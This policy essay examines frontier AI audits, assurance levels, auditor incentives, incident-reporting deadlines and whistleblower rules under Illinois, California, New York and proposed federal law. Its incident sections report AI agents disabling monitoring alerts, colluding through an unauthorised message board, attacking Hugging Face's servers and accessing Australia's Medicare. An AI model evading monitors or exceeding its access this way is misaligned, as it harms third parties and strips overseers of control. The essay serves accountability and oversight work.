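An audit tests a company against a stated claim or standard, so its findings are narrower than an embedded evaluator's but easier to compare across companies and years. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. Under both, the developer would hire and pay its own auditor.

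### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. An auditor first has to make this claim precise enough to check. She needs to know which agents and months it covers, and whether "monitors" means software records the agents' actions or somebody reads the alerts.

She then gathers evidence, such as the monitor's settings, its logs and interviews with the engineers who can switch it off. To test the claim, she might pick 60 hours at random from the past year and check that the monitor was running in each. If it had been off 5% of the time, the chance of finding 60 good hours would be

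0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

If the auditor found no lapses in her sample, she could report with about 95% confidence that the monitor ran at least 95% of the time. She should also plant simulated sabotage, because a monitor can run all year and still fail to detect sabotage.

The 95% figure holds only if the logs are genuine. If the company could have edited them, the auditor has to say so when she states how confident she is. Her report should also give the scope, the methods and any exceptions she found. Someone then has to check that the company fixed them.

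An audit goes out of date when the company replaces the monitor or gives the agents new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. It proposes periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, extra reviews after a serious incident, and automated checks of settings that change daily. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

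### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves, because two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invented monitor.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The monitor worked in the auditor's tests, provided that the company described it truthfully |
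| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The company uses the monitor as it claims, unless it deceived the auditor with some care |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The claim holds across the company and depends little on its word, though deception remains possible |
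| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | The claim holds even if the company tried to fake the evidence |

AAL-1 was the industry's best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably comes closer to AAL-2. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so no audit available today should satisfy a reader who suspects the company of elaborate fraud.

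Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The levels are useful anyway, because they discourage an auditor from presenting a week of tests as proof that a company is safe. None of the American laws uses the levels, but Illinois will require each audit report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, which should let an informed reader estimate the level.

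### What Illinois requires

The Illinois audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks and disclosure. According to the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough power.

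The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can make her read sensitive material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These precautions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for her to prove later what she saw.

The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days after the developer receives it. Under the statute, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general get only the redacted copy, even on request, although Cooley writes that the developer must give them "the audit report". The developer makes the redactions, subject to the law's limits, so officials may be unable to judge whether it has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed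 plus five years, and the attorney general could perhaps obtain it in a lawsuit.

An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the report may supply the evidence. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". That helps enforcement, but it also gives developers another reason to prefer auditors who write mild reports.

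### California's two kinds of auditor

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. Mondaq reports that Governor Newsom's September order moved up the opening of the register. However, Mondaq gives two conflicting dates for the new deadline, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

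The auditor gives the report to the company that hired her. It must cover the results, the limits of the audit, remedies for any deficiencies and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to publish the report or send it to the state, and it describes penalties only for auditors, so a company can apparently keep a bad report private and ignore it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration, and the state can refer her to the attorney general.

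SB 813 lets auditors with expertise in assessing AI risk apply for a voluntary credential as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO must report every year to the state and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but not on the companies it has examined.

The main benefit to a developer may come in court. Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Read literally, the clause covers whether an audit was performed, not what it found, so a company might try to claim credit for an audit whose warnings it ignored, though a sensible judge would want to know the findings.

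### The two examinations in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit resembles the Illinois one, but the bill would also have an IVO continuously assess the largest developers. The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the IVO could subcontract specialised work but would remain fully responsible for it.

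This is the only one of these schemes in which an auditor's finding would lead directly to an official decision about a model. It also makes candour riskier for auditors, because an IVO's referral might trigger an order that costs its client billions of dollars, and the client could hire a different IVO next time.

The table compares these schemes with the proposals that California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November 2026. The entries for the federal bill follow the July text.

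| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who does it | Who sees the findings | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, Illinois | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework; internal controls | Competent third party that the developer hires | Public and state see a redacted report | No automatic consequence; the attorney general can sue over a violation |
| AB 1405, California | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | The company | None for the company under AB 1405 itself |
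| SB 813, California | The same kind of audit, by someone with expertise in AI risk | IVO designated by the state, if the company wants one | No duty to publish | None automatic; the audit may be relevant in court |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the framework | Independent auditor | Public, federal officials and participating state attorneys general see a redacted report | Civil penalties for violations |
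| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Adequacy of the framework, governance and safeguards | Federally licensed IVO that the developer hires | The IVO refers imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce | Possible emergency order; civil penalties for violations |
| California's November proposals | Compliance with state standards throughout a model's development and use | Licensed IVO, perhaps assigned by the state | State regulators see unredacted findings | Possible emergency shutdown by the state |

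### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a framework commits a company to adding safeguards if a model scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test, recorded the right score and added the safeguards when it should have. Someone judging the framework's adequacy asks whether 60% is a sensible limit and whether the test would detect a dangerous model.

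Illinois has chosen to audit compliance. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the state's audit "relatively modest" for this reason, and points out that several developers' commitments are too vague to audit. One example is a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which remains true even if it consults no experts.

Compliance audits can still settle important disputes, such as the one over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to internal documents could have checked how staff interpreted the framework's ambiguous passage before the release, when they had less reason to choose the convenient interpretation.

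An audit of adequacy needs a standard set by someone other than the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, but technology trade groups opposed it, partly because no accepted safety standards or auditing methods existed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty will encourage people to develop the missing methods. This reply is plausible for compliance audits but less reassuring for audits of adequacy, because experts still disagree about which test results show that a model is safe.

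Legislators have hesitated over whether audits should judge adequacy as well as compliance. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" among the audits it covered, but the final law does not. The FRONTIER Act addresses adequacy in two ways. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework, so even a compliance audit would check more than rules the developer chose for itself. An IVO would then judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for each model's benefits to outweigh it. A team that is excellent at finding security flaws may not know how to estimate a model's benefits, and two honest IVOs could disagree widely. A developer free to choose between them would probably hire the one with the more favourable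 view.

Under California's November proposals, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The IVOs would have plenty of technical discretion but would not have to decide how much danger the public should accept. The proposals are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

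### What a lenient auditor gains

Illinois and California both forbid companies from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. This stops the crudest kind of influence, but an auditor may still hope the client will hire her again.

Suppose that an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer, and that after a mild report it has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. Its expected future profit from that client is

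0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = $9 million.

A harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, after which the usual 90% applies. The expected future profit falls to

0.5 × (1 + 9) = $5 million.

An honest report therefore costs the firm $4 million, or four years' profit. Its fee for the audit is the same either way, so a rule about the fee would not remove the incentive to report dishonestly. The legislature could remove that incentive by preventing the client from deciding who gets the next contract, or outweigh it by making a dishonest report cost the auditor more.

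### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested both ideas on real auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator had certified the auditors as qualified.

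The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists assigned 233 at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Staff from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements to see whether the auditors had told the truth.
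- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Faulty equipment would have scattered them on both sides, so the pattern suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

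Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the change, since each firm had the same skills and equipment under both systems.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If pollution followed a bell curve, this moderate improvement would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Better auditing seems to have worked because a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders.

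### How much of it applies to AI

Illinois and the federal bill would both have the company pick and pay its own auditor, the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Auditors there commonly filed false reports even though they were certified and legally required to report the truth. This is a strong reason to doubt that licensing alone will keep AI auditors honest.

The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to AI audits. Soot has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, so a second team can repeat the measurement. An AI auditor could repeat some tests if the company kept a copy of the model, its settings and the relevant logs. But two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, and there would be no objective measurement for deciding which auditor to reward. Repeat checks would work best on test scores, security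 settings and the completeness of records.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so it could easily assign auditors at random. The United States has only a few large frontier developers and not many qualified auditors. Suppose there are five developers and four competent audit firms, and no firm may work for two rivals at once because of the risk to the developers' secrets. One developer will have no auditor unless the state relaxes that rule or helps create more firms.

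The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. A legislature that adopts random assignment without the repeat checks would be relying on a combination that the trial did not test.

### Assignment, fees and licences

CalMatters reports that California's panel suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. If an official chose the auditing firm for a fixed three-year term, the developer could not reward a mild report with another contract. The auditor would also have time to learn how the company works, which annual rotation would prevent. The official would still have to resist companies' lobbying for or against particular auditors.

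Assigning auditors works better with pooled fees, because a developer that pays its auditor directly can argue over every extra day of testing. Each company would pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund would pay the auditor. The panel instead proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. With a 20% surcharge, an extra $1 million of testing would cost a developer $1.2 million. It is odd to tax testing this way unless the state decides how much testing is necessary.

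Auditors can face pressure even from developers that don't pay them. METR takes no payment from the large developers, but Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies will want to keep working with them. A legal right of access, which Illinois and the federal bill both provide, would relieve this pressure in a way that pooled fees would not.

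A revocable licence makes dishonesty more expensive. In the earlier example, a firm gains $4 million by writing a mild report. If it has three such clients, losing its licence would cost it 3 × $9 million = $27 million in expected future profit. Even with only a 20% chance that someone exposes the dishonest report, the expected loss is $5.4 million, which is enough to deter the firm. If it has just one client, however, the expected loss is

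0.2 × $9 million = $1.8 million,

and the firm still profits from leniency. The AI auditing market will have few clients at first, so licensing should be combined with a high chance of exposure.

SB 813 already lists reasons California might suspend or end an IVO's designation, including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. But the designation is a voluntary credential, and an IVO that lost it could apparently carry on as an ordinary registered auditor unless the state also removed it from the register. The November proposals would turn the credential into a licence that the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or expertise. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. Such a body could repeat part of an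 audit without warning, as the technical colleges did in Gujarat.

### Shares and job offers

An auditor that owns shares in a client has a reason to protect the client's reputation. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, but the statute does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a profitable consulting contract. An audit firm that earns $2 million from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it would have more to lose than most small shareholders. A clear limit on other work for the same client would deal with this.

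The prospect of a job creates a similar problem, because developers can probably offer good auditors much higher pay. ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces an earlier version of the bill that barred an auditor from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The legislative summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could begin negotiating as soon as the audit is over.

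The rule in the other direction is stricter. According to Mondaq, an audit firm may not assign someone to audit a subject they were responsible for at the audited company during the previous 12 months. This prevents people from judging their own recent work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods in both directions.

Few people can examine frontier models, and many of them learned how at the companies. If auditing a developer rules out working there for years, some of the best candidates will refuse to do it. A 12-month wait, paid if necessary, seems a reasonable compromise. The auditor could still get a job there afterwards, but the company would have to make the offer long after any favour from the auditor.

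### Auditors' resources

METR's $71 million in recent commitments is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator but very little compared with what the companies it examines spend. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for the "very large" tier would spend about $9.1 million a day on AI, so METR's commitments would cover less than eight days of that spending.

Auditors don't need to match a company's budget, because checking a model is far cheaper than training one. Suppose that Illinois has eight large developers and each annual audit occupies ten people for four months. The total is

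8 × 10 × 4 = 320 person-months,

or about 27 people working for a year. A large accounting firm could find 27 people tomorrow. They could check whether a company kept its records and followed its procedures, and AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the market by exempting licensed accountants in good standing from some of its requirements. They would have more trouble judging whether a test had drawn out a model's full abilities. Illinois deals with this by requiring an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety.

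*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the November proposals call for independent testing at all stages of training, development and deployment. This would require many more people. If each of the eight developers had a permanent team of 20, the state would need 160 auditors with skills that are already scarce. A sudden mandate could then fill the market with firms that can write reports but have little other expertise. The state could avoid this by starting with compliance audits and tests for the few most dangerous capabilities, then adding more as it licensed more auditors.

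### Internal auditors

Companies could do some of the auditing themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes that each developer set up a team to assess whether its risk management works. Such teams are common in large companies. Usually, the managers who run a project handle its risks, a separate group advises and checks them, and the internal auditors examine both. The auditors report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive, so that the people they examine don't control what the board learns.

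An internal auditor might discover that a safety team tests models on schedule but that managers approve releases before reading the results. She could tell the board that week, whereas an outside auditor might not arrive for months. She could also see trade secrets that the company would hesitate to show an outsider, check whether staff had followed earlier recommendations, and hear employees' concerns. Schuett argues that this would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks.

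He also acknowledges that an internal audit team creates extra work, can fall under the influence of senior managers, and depends on its members' ability to recognise poor practice. A more basic limitation for anyone outside the company is that the team's members depend on the company for their salaries and may own its shares, which Illinois would not allow in an outside auditor. They also report to a board that may have approved the risky decision under review, and they have no duty to tell the public.

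An internal team can still make outside auditors more effective. If the team has already checked a year of monitoring records, the outside auditor can repeat a random sample of those checks and spend the rest of her time on matters the company preferred not to examine.

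## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak up

Evaluators and auditors arrive at times that somebody has chosen, but a developer's AI agents may be working every hour of the year. Suppose that outsiders examine a company for four weeks a year, and that an accident lasting two and a half days begins at a random moment. The chance that any of it falls within their visit is

(28 + 2.5) ÷ 365 ≈ 8%.

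Outsiders can search a company's records for past accidents if the company kept them. Otherwise they will learn of an accident only if the company reports it, an employee speaks up or a victim notices. The American laws on frontier models require companies to report some incidents, and California's also protects some employees who come forward.

### What a company must report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of four events is a critical safety incident:

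- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

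A company whose weights were stolen would therefore not have to tell California until somebody was hurt, when it would be too late for the state to warn hospitals or power companies. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the law's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only the rule on deception can require a report before anyone is hurt. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats California's list almost word for word.

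The FRONTIER Act would cover much more, because the July text from the U.S. House drops the condition of death or injury. Any theft of weights or loss of control would count. The bill does not define loss of control, and its exemption for tests applies only to the rule on deception. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the bill would apparently have required a report each time.

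An agency could handle that many reports. If five developers each filed 80 reports a year and an official spent two days on each one, the work would take 800 days, or about four full-time staff. A more serious problem is that companies could interpret "loss of control" narrowly to avoid filing, so the regulator would need to define the term.

The rule on deception is hard to apply, even though all three American texts agree on it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint in California's lawsuit. But an agent that openly switches off a monitor because the monitor slows down a task may not have deceived anyone. The company would also have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides that no incident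 occurred, it files no report for the state to question.

The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of serious incident. A company that has signed it must report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. One possible reason for allowing less time for a breach than for a death is that a breach can keep spreading while the company prepares its report.

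### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack and announced this the next day. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and outside investigators published their findings the same day.

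The table shows each reporting deadline, assuming the time is counted from OpenAI's finding on 20 July. New York's law was not yet in force, and the American entries other than that law and SB 53 are only proposals.

| Law or proposal | Time allowed | Latest date | Would its definition have covered the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's November proposals | 48 hours | 22 July | Doubtful, unless the definition changes too |
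| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | 23 July | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | 23 July | Yes, as a loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Probably |
| SB 53, California | 15 days | 4 August | Doubtful |

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the deception rule in California and New York could apply. The rule's exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not trying to provoke deception. But a lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just escaped from it, and that the incident revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it is unclear whether a law on catastrophic AI risk covers this event, the law's definition is too narrow, and a shorter deadline would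 not fix that.

OpenAI's public announcement came before every date in the table. Even a 48-hour deadline would have expired nine days after the attack ended. A shorter deadline matters more when a company wants to delay reporting, because under the 15-day rule OpenAI could have waited more than three weeks after the attack to tell the state.

The three texts also differ on when the count starts. In New York and under the federal bill, the 72 hours begin once a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's view on 20 July that its agents had "probably" done it would have been enough to start the count. In California, the count starts on the day the company discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its engineers are certain. All three texts shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent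 risk of death or serious injury.

### Incidents that the company does not notice

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the access, so a deadline that begins at discovery would not yet have started. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline regardless of which day in August it found out. Even a one-hour deadline would not have led OpenAI to notify the Australians in June or July, because it had not yet noticed the access.

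California's law makes this kind of delay hard to measure. A report must give the date of the incident but doesn't have to say when the company discovered it. Officials therefore can't tell from the required information whether the company met the 15-day limit or how long its monitoring missed the problem. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce ask for more information, which could include the discovery date.

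Legislators could also require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to search those records at set intervals. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents. If a developer's framework promised weekly searches of its agents' records, the developer would break the law by not doing them. A company that promised only to "monitor appropriately" would face much less legal risk.

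Companies can also be slow to disclose an incident after they discover it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. Better monitoring would not have shortened this delay. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

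Around the start of October, OpenAI said that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One case involved the Australian government for a second time. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) notes that an alert did not always mean that the agents had reached confidential information. The incident rules in SB 53, RAISE and the federal bill require a developer to inform officials, but not the organisation that its agents attacked. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require the developer to warn the victim. An AI incident law should require this too, because the victim is usually the one who can change the passwords.

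### What happens to a report

A report to California can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company may add information later but doesn't have to. The EU Code requires a final report once the company has resolved a serious incident, so the regulator should eventually learn the cause.

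Members of the public can also file reports in California, as Hugging Face could have done in July. However, the state's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the reports that developers send, and it "may" review the others. This is a strange priority for a system meant to catch incidents that companies miss or prefer not to mention, and the office should at least read reports from victims.

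The public will see very little of any report. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor anonymised totals every year from January 2027. New York will start a year later. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe a security hole that the company has not yet closed. But totals cannot show whether the same company keeps having the same accident. The states could publish each report after a delay, with the dangerous details removed.

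If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, the state can let companies follow that rule instead, even if California then receives no report. New York has a similar arrangement but requires companies to send it a copy at the same time as they report to the federal government. The law firm Wiley calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law, but the right to a copy could matter more if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, because a state attorney general would have to opt in to receive the federal reports.

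### The outside investigation

In an incident report, a company gives its own account. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR sent two people and Redwood Research sent one, Ryan Greenblatt. Mother Jones reports that they spent two days at OpenAI's offices and that the company then invited them back twice, for six days in all. This work was separate from the two nonprofits' trial of OpenAI's monitoring system that same summer.

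METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, securing the answers would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The three investigators would each have had to read about 3,900 messages and files a day, or one every seven or eight seconds for eight hours, to get through all 70,000 in six days. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing and why.

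Because of these limits, METR's figures for the size of the attack deserve more confidence than its explanation of the agents' motives. A computer can count messages, and a person can check the count. But to work out what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve, someone has to read the messages in context, and a summary by an unreliable agent could leave out a conversation that pointed to a different motive.

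The investigators also depended on OpenAI's permission. Critics complained that OpenAI gave METR too little time and access, according to Nolan. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, can demand records and testimony from an airline even if the airline objects. None of the incident rules in SB 53, RAISE or the federal bill creates a comparable body for AI. The METR and Redwood report gave the public far more information than California's form requires, but another developer could decline to invite investigators.

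### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has missed, misclassified or concealed. They often know about it long before an outsider could, but they risk their jobs by speaking up. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent them.

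A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

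The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. California's older whistleblower law may cover reports to that office. It protects employees in general, including those outside safety teams, when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency or inside the company.

Whether an employee outside the safety team is protected can depend on whether she reports a suspected violation of the law or only a danger. Suppose an engineer who builds a chat product notices that agents have been switching off a monitor. If the company's safety framework promises that the monitor will always run, she can report a suspected breach of the framework, and therefore of SB 53. If the framework makes no such specific promise, she may know of a danger but have no violation to report. A safety researcher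 with the same information could rely on the danger alone, provided it was specific and serious enough. A vague framework therefore weakens employees' protection and makes the company harder to audit.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the employee accuses. This could get a warning past a manager who wants to suppress it. Anonymity protects employees less when only a few people know the fact they are reporting.

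SB 53 helps employees most in court. An employee must show that her protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This higher standard suits these disputes because the company holds most of the records. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

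The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. New Yorkers can still use the state's general labour law, which protects reports to a supervisor or a public body about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

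The three fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

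Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next".

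OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. It said that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also agrees with the researchers that developers need to preserve their ability to monitor models, but it does not describe the breach.

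The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outsiders, and OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information. The two sides disagree about whether the three shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI would have minded if they had not also been critics. Outsiders cannot settle either question without the investigation's findings.

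Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that existing law protects Californians who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan concludes from this that the researchers probably would not legally qualify as whistleblowers.

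That is probably right about anything they told METR, but SB 53 could still apply to what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak says he had raised his concerns there for months. He seems likely to have been a covered employee, given his work on the investigation. If he told someone with authority over him, the disclosure went to the right person. He would still have to show that he reasonably believed there was a specific and substantial danger. A warning about a particular system that could cause a catastrophe would be stronger than a general warning that monitoring was getting harder, which might not be enough.

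If he succeeded and also showed that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for mishandling information even if he had never given those warnings. Clear records of a serious leak could prove that, but a vague objection to how he talked to METR probably could not. The letter would not help the researchers show that their warnings contributed to their dismissals, because they wrote it after they lost their jobs.

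Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR less than six weeks later, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The dismissals' effect on the remaining employees is harder to observe. An engineer who decides not to mention a problem to an evaluator leaves no record, and the evaluator's report will look the same as if there had been no problem.

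### Contractors and conversations with evaluators

SB 53 protects employees and does not mention contractors. A freelance tester who finds that a model can evade its monitor could lose her contract for telling the attorney general and have no claim under the law. California may treat her as an employee if the company has wrongly labelled her a contractor, but that would not help a truly independent specialist. The METR staff who have desks at Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees either, so their only rights to speak out are those METR negotiated with the company.

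Some laws are broader. New York's general labour law covers certain independent contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers self-employed workers and the staff of contractors and subcontractors. It also protects some public disclosures for which an employee in San Francisco could lawfully be fired, such as those made when the authorities fail to act on a report in time or the public faces imminent danger.

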